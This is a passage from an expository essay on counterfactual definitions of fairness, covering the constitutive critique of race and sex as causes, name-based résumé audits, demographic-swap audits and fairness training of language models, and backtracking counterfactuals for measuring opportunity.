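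Other defenders replace race with something more specific. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), Sen and Wasow divide race into several constituents and count worse treatment because of any of them as discrimination, while Weinberger looks at the effects of signals of race. The paper objects that both proposals give up the idea that race itself causes worse treatment, although fairness criteria for algorithms seem to rely on it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most researchers in causal inference now define the effect of race as the effect of *perceived* race. Kasirzadeh and Smart think the same problem arises for perceived race, because people disagree about what they perceive when they perceive race.

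That last objection seems too strong for a particular decision. We don't need a complete theory of race to ask how an employer would have responded to a different name on a form. But the answer covers much less than counterfactual fairness does. Suppose a law school ranks applicants by test score and never learns their race. Perceived race then has no effect on its decisions, even if unequal schooling caused the whole racial gap in scores.

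Silva also says that counterfactual fairness is a tool for choosing what information a new predictor may use, and that it was developed with little interest in judging whether existing decisions were fair. Kohler-Hausmann's argument is mainly about detecting discrimination, so it applies most strongly to a use that Silva disclaims. A developer can remove a modelled effect of group membership from test scores without claiming to have defined discrimination, but still has to defend the causal model and the decision to remove that effect.

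### What the constitutive account offers instead

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to draw *constitutive diagrams* showing the practices, beliefs and social relations that make a category what it is. We would then ask how the meaning of being a woman would change if, for example, people stopped associating mathematics with men, rather than asking how a university would have treated a woman if she had been a man. Kohler-Hausmann adds that we also need a moral theory of what is fair, given what the categories are.

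On this account, a finding that women and men fare equally within each department wouldn't clear the university of discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that it helps to know how women would fare in a world where as many women as men applied to mathematics, because we are concerned with a world where they don't. Even a precise and correct estimate of a well-defined direct effect might therefore be the wrong evidence.

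The proposal is much less developed than the method it would replace. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't work out a constitutive diagram for sex, and they leave aside how to decide which features belong in one. They also accept that acting on sex isn't always wrong, so two people could agree on a diagram and still disagree about Berkeley. Path-specific fairness allows the same disagreement, but it produces a prediction once someone has chosen a causal model and the unfair paths. A law school that adopted the constitutive account might better understand why the gap in test scores matters, but it would need another method to predict a grade for the applicant who scored 36.

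## Can discrimination be tested without changing who a person is?

An employer reading a résumé sees only signs of the applicant's race, such as a name. An experimenter can change the name without deciding what else about the applicant's life would be different if their race were different. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They assigned distinctively white or distinctively black names at random, so the two groups of résumés were equally good on average. About 10% of the résumés with white names led to a callback, compared with about 6.5% of those with black names.

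Overlap is no problem here, because any name can go on any résumé. But the experiment shows only that the names affected callbacks, not what employers inferred from them. Names also signal social class, since more educated parents tend to choose different names from less educated ones. An employer who passed over Lakisha may have been reacting to her race, to an assumed poor background, or to both. Within each race, Bertrand and Mullainathan found no clear link between callbacks and the education of the mothers who typically chose each name, but they had only nine names for each combination of race and sex.

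It is hard to remove a name's class signal and keep its race signal. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people to guess race from a name. Participants were less likely to recognise a black name as black if it was more common among children of educated mothers. An experimenter who used only such names would weaken both signals. We can therefore be confident about the effect of a particular set of names, but we have to assume something about what the names convey to call it the effect of perceived race.

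### Would any rewording change the answer?

Researchers audit language models in a similar way, by changing a name, a pronoun or a stated race in a prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues tested how much of the effect comes from rewording alone. They used 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam, excluding those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. When they swapped all the gendered words, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of the questions.

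For comparison, they had another language model reword one randomly chosen sentence in each question, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of the text. This changed the answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). In a model with 70 billion parameters, gender swaps changed 7.4% of answers and rewording changed 6.0%, a small difference that was less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.04).

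A gender swap should be compared with a rewording that changes a similar amount of text. When the researchers reworded 5% of a medical case, a model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. A gender swap that alters a few words would look harmless compared with a heavy rewording.

Their statistical remedy compares the two edits question by question. If *p* is the original prompt, *p*′ the gender-swapped version and *p*″ the reworded one, they calculate

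Δ = d(*p*, *p*′) − d(*p*, *p*″),

where d measures how far the model's answer probabilities moved. They then test whether the average Δ is above zero. Using probabilities makes the test more sensitive, because a model that becomes 85% confident instead of 95% has changed even though its answer is the same.

Yang and colleagues used this approach to re-examine an earlier study, which had concluded that gender and writing style influenced models' medical decisions more than human experts' decisions. They ran 120 tests on two models and found an effect larger than that of rewording in only five, none of which involved gender. All five were tests of the smaller model with an edit that added exclamations and words such as "really".

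Testing an edit's effect requires comparing it with the effect of rewording the question, because asking a model the same question repeatedly measures only random variation. In 14 of 24 comparisons, an edit changed the answers more than random variation did, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of rewording.

### What the comparison can miss

Swapping the gender in a question also changes its wording, so the change in a model's score combines the effects of both. Suppose rewording moves the score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and describing the person as a woman lowers it by a further 0.3. The typical size of the change is then √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04, only 4% more than with rewording alone. With 100 questions, a test that measures only the size of the changes would probably miss this effect. But random changes tend to cancel out when averaged with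 their signs, so the average change over 100 questions would be about −0.3, with a standard error of 0.1. A consistent bias is therefore much easier to detect from the signed average than from the size of the changes.

Yang and colleagues tested for this with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. They used a model to classify each person's profession, and regressed the change in its score on the direction of the gender swap. Changing the subject of a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. The model's probabilities were usually much closer to 0% or 100%, so gender swaps changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did.

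In a set of scenarios about decisions such as whether to approve a loan, describing someone as black instead of white changed one model's log-odds by as much as 1, yet no demographic change had a clearly larger effect than the baseline, which was the effect of rewording. Yang and colleagues say this means the demographic effects can't be distinguished from the effects of rewording, but doesn't show that there is no bias. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too high.

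The comparison also doesn't show that a model is safe to use. If changing a patient's gender changes the diagnosis 15% of the time, and rephrasing one sentence changes it 14% of the time, the model isn't singling out women, but its advice is unreliable for everyone.

### When a swapped prompt makes no sense

Swapping the gendered words in a medical question can turn a pregnant woman into a pregnant man. Auditors can filter out such obvious cases, but a prompt may contain many weaker clues to gender. Suppose an auditor changes "he" to "she" in a story but leaves a typically male name and hobbies. The combination is unusual, and the model may still treat the person as a man. Changing the name and hobbies too makes the prompt more natural, but the difference in the answers may then come from the hobbies rather than gender.

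Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue that generative models are not "counterfactually consistent", although audits assume that a model behaves the same way when only a protected attribute changes. Models infer such attributes from other clues, change their tone when a person's identity changes, and can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers recommend paired prompts and controlled random settings, so that auditors don't mistake the effect of a prompt for the effect of a group.

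The kind of prompt can reverse an audit's verdict. Vladimirova and colleagues had one model write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. Stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of its texts about every group when it continued a story, but in no more than 5% for any group when it wrote a human-resources memo. An auditor who used 5% as the limit would flag the model on the stories and clear it on the memos. A high rate for every group does not by itself mean that the model treats the groups unequally.

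They also criticise audits that discard prompts a model refuses to answer. If a model refuses requests about one group more often, this is itself a difference in treatment, and an audit of only the completed answers will miss it.

### When a different answer is right

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that treats each audit as a software test. The tester specifies the prompt's purpose, the preceding conversation, the model's settings and a similarity threshold for the answers. CAFFE then generates pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and a pair fails if the similarity of its answers falls below the threshold.

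The researchers required a similarity of 0.9 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Across 10,858 pairs, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the tests, Mistral-7B failed 88% and Llama 2 failed 93%. These rates depend heavily on the similarity measure. With a different measure, at most 6% of GPT-4o mini's pairs failed. The researchers chose the measure that found the most failures, which makes sense only if most of the differences it finds are unfair. The test also has no baseline for how similar the answers would be if a prompt were reworded without changing the group.

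CAFFE's examples include a pair of prompts about how emotional sensitivity affects people's lives, one about gay men and the other about straight men. A good answer might mention stigma for gay men but not for straight men. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different answers can both be appropriate and leave the final judgement to a human tester.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) make that judgement in advance. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as black or white, or as female or male, and gave each pair one of three labels.

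| Label | Pairs | Good answers to the two prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ where the attribute matters | A list of notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | May differ or not | Advice before a blind date |

A pair counts as dependent if, for example, the attribute changes a health risk or makes one prompt factually impossible. Of the 1,144 pairs based on health questions, 87 (about 8%) were dependent. An audit that required identical answers to both prompts in these pairs would penalise correct medical advice. Demir and colleagues developed the labelling rules with domain experts and used a language model to apply them. They acknowledge that the labels involve contestable moral judgements.

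### Training a model to give the same advice

Demir and colleagues used the invariant pairs to train a small language model to treat groups alike. Its answers to the two prompts in a pair could use different names and pronouns, but they were supposed to give the same advice in the same tone and assume the same level of ability.

The reward model contributed to the problem. On average, it scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, and the gap was similar when the prompt described a man instead of a woman. This constant gap doesn't affect training that compares only answers to the same prompt. But answers also scored higher with the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Training on these rewards therefore encourages a model to tailor its answers to each group.

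Making the average rewards for the two prompts equal isn't a reliable solution, because the Bradley–Terry model compares only answers to the same prompt, which leaves scores for different prompts without a common scale. The researchers therefore score both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let *x* be the prompt about a woman, *y* an answer to it, and *y*′ an answer to the prompt about a man. Training reduces

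(E[r(*x*, *y*)] − E[r(*x*, τ(*y*′))])²,

where r is the reward and τ replaces "he" with "she" and makes similar swaps. They add the same term for the prompt about a man. Any constant bonus for a prompt cancels out, since both sets of answers receive it.

Ordinary training with the reward model made the answers more helpful but less equal. The new method made them about as helpful and scored best on equal treatment in open-ended answers, but none of the methods tested fully prevented bias from growing during training. A simpler method that encouraged the same next-word probabilities for both prompts did well on tests with fixed choices, but its longer answers to the two prompts diverged.

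Other language models scored the open-ended answers. Each judge saw only one answer and had to estimate how its assessment would change if the person belonged to the other group. The scores therefore depend partly on the judges' assumptions about what that change would involve.

All these audits and training methods leave the rest of the prompt fixed. Some newer methods also change other details that the attribute affects. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) compares changing only the sensitive entry in a person's record with letting a language model also change any other entries it predicts would be affected. The second option leaves the disputed question of what race or sex affects to the language model's implicit knowledge.

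*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) lets the user choose which causal effects to remove. For example, someone generating fictional job applicants can remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep the effects that pass through education. This makes the choice explicit, but the user still needs a causal diagram in which sex has separate effects.

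### What would explain a different outcome?

With a backtracking counterfactual, which changes the starting conditions but not the causal laws, we can keep the protected attribute fixed. We ask what besides her sex could have been different for a woman to get the job, instead of how the employer would have treated her if she had been a man.

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through a small numerical model. We can interpret it as a job application:

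- test score = training + luck
- rating = training + test score + interview

Suppose an applicant has 1 unit of training, 1 unit of luck and an interview result of −1. The test score and the rating are both 2. What would the rating have been if the test score had been 3?

| How the score becomes 3 | Training | Luck | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention: someone changes the score | 1 | 1 | 3 |
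| Backtracking: better luck | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Backtracking: more training | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Backtracking: some of both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Only backtracking changes the causes, as with the flame on the gas grill. Extra training raises the rating both directly and by raising the test score.

An employer can use the intervention to learn how much the test score itself affects the rating, while an applicant can use backtracking to learn what could have led to a higher score. Psychologists have found that people tend to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but usually don't when asked about its effects.

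To choose among the backtracking answers, we need to say how likely each imagined background is, given the actual one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues express this as a probability distribution, P(U\* | U), where U is the actual background and U\* the imagined one. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Update the joint probabilities of U and U\*, using both the facts and the imagined outcome.
2. Add up the probabilities over U, which leaves a distribution for U\* alone.
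3. Put U\* into the unchanged equations to predict the other variables.

Suppose imagined values of training and luck follow normal distributions centred on the actual values. If *r* is the variance for training divided by the variance for luck, the expected rating is

3 + *r* / (1 + *r*).

If training and luck can change equally easily, *r* is 1 and the expected rating is 3.5. If training has four times luck's variance, the expected rating is 3.8, and if it has a quarter of luck's variance, the expected rating is 3.2. We can't tell from the applicant's record which value of *r* to use.

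### Measuring opportunity with group membership fixed

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) applies this idea to discrimination. In its example, an employer offers a job to everyone in the majority group, but only to qualified people in the minority. Suppose qualifications follow the same normal distribution in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and "qualified" means above 0.

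A minority applicant with a qualification value of −1 doesn't get the job. If we changed the applicant's group, the employer would make an offer, so the hiring rule fails ordinary counterfactual fairness. Bynum and colleagues instead keep the group fixed and ask what qualifications would lead to an offer. A minority applicant needs a value above 0, while a majority applicant gets an offer at any value. Minority applicants who get offers have an average value of 0.8, compared with 0 for majority applicants.

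To turn this into a test, someone must choose an *opportunity set* S, the changeable characteristics that represent a person's opportunities. One version of the test requires

P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, G = g) = P(S\* | Ŷ\* = y\*, G = g′)

for every decision y\* and every pair of groups g and g′. This means that the imagined people who receive a given decision should have the same distribution of qualifications in each group. A related measure, *required effort*, is the distance between a person's actual characteristics and those that would lead to a different decision.

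An employer can fail the test even if it ignores group membership. In one simulation, unequal access to training gave two age groups different qualifications. Every model the researchers tried failed an individual version of the test, and they point out that even random decisions would fail. If an employer tosses a coin, the people who get offers have the same qualifications as their group as a whole, so those qualifications still differ between the age groups. In the law school data, when test scores were part of the opportunity set, no predictor passed, including a random one and one that satisfied the original definition of counterfactual fairness.

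Bynum and colleagues conclude that society would have to change the process that made qualifications unequal. Someone who considers the difference acceptable can leave the unequal qualification out of S, and some predictors may then pass the test. The test can therefore reveal unequal opportunity, but a predictor's failure doesn't show that the employer discriminated.

This approach doesn't change anyone's race or sex, and the researchers say it doesn't require separate mechanisms that we could alter one at a time. That removes much of the constitutive objection, but we still have to decide which parts of a person's background are tied to their group before we can hold the group fixed and vary their other characteristics. In the simulation, the researchers assume that those parts can be separated from the factors a person could change, but someone who accepts the constitutive account may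 doubt this.

### Choosing what may change

If every background condition can vary, an explanation may include changes unrelated to the outcome. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) lets the user choose a *scope*, the set of background conditions that may change, while all others keep their actual values.

In the job example, the rating would be 3 if only luck may change and 4 if only training may change. If only the interview may change, the question has no answer, because the interview doesn't affect the test score. With no restriction, the interview result could change too, which would make the rating less certain for no good reason.

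A scope fixes background conditions, but some of the variables they influence can still change. De Aguas and Jullum used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then imagined changes that would give 200 people a favourable prediction. When only the background condition for education could change, working hours still rose in 77% of the successful scenarios on average, because education affected hours in their model. Under some conditions, these scenarios are equivalent to modified treatment policies for the variables the model uses.

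The results also depended on how strongly the imagined background correlated with the actual one. When all background conditions could change, the average chance of a favourable prediction was 8.9% if the imagined background was independent of the actual one, and 5.1% if the two were strongly correlated. When only the condition for education could change, the figures were 7.6% and 3.2% respectively.

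We can't determine from data which link is right, because we observe each person's actual circumstances but never the imagined circumstances paired with them. The correlation between the test scores one person would get as a member of two different groups is similarly unknown. De Aguas and Jullum recommend reporting results for several possible links, or calculating the range of answers those links allow.

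That range can be very wide. They asked what share of people whose prediction changed from unfavourable to favourable would have at least a bachelor's degree in the imagined scenario. In 16 of 18 versions of the analysis, the answer could be anything from 0% to 100% when they used only the separate distributions of actual and imagined outcomes. Once they also specified how many people changed from unfavourable to favourable, the median range was about 12 percentage points wide. But that count describes how actual and imagined outcomes are linked, so it has to come from the model too.

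Backtracking has another limitation when variables always move together. Suppose everyone in one group attended the same school and nobody else did. One employer rejects members of the group, and another rejects anyone from that school. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that models that give the same results for every set of background conditions also give the same backtracking answers, so backtracking can't distinguish the two employers. An experimenter could distinguish them by sending both employers résumés for group members who attended a different school, a combination that never occurs in the population.
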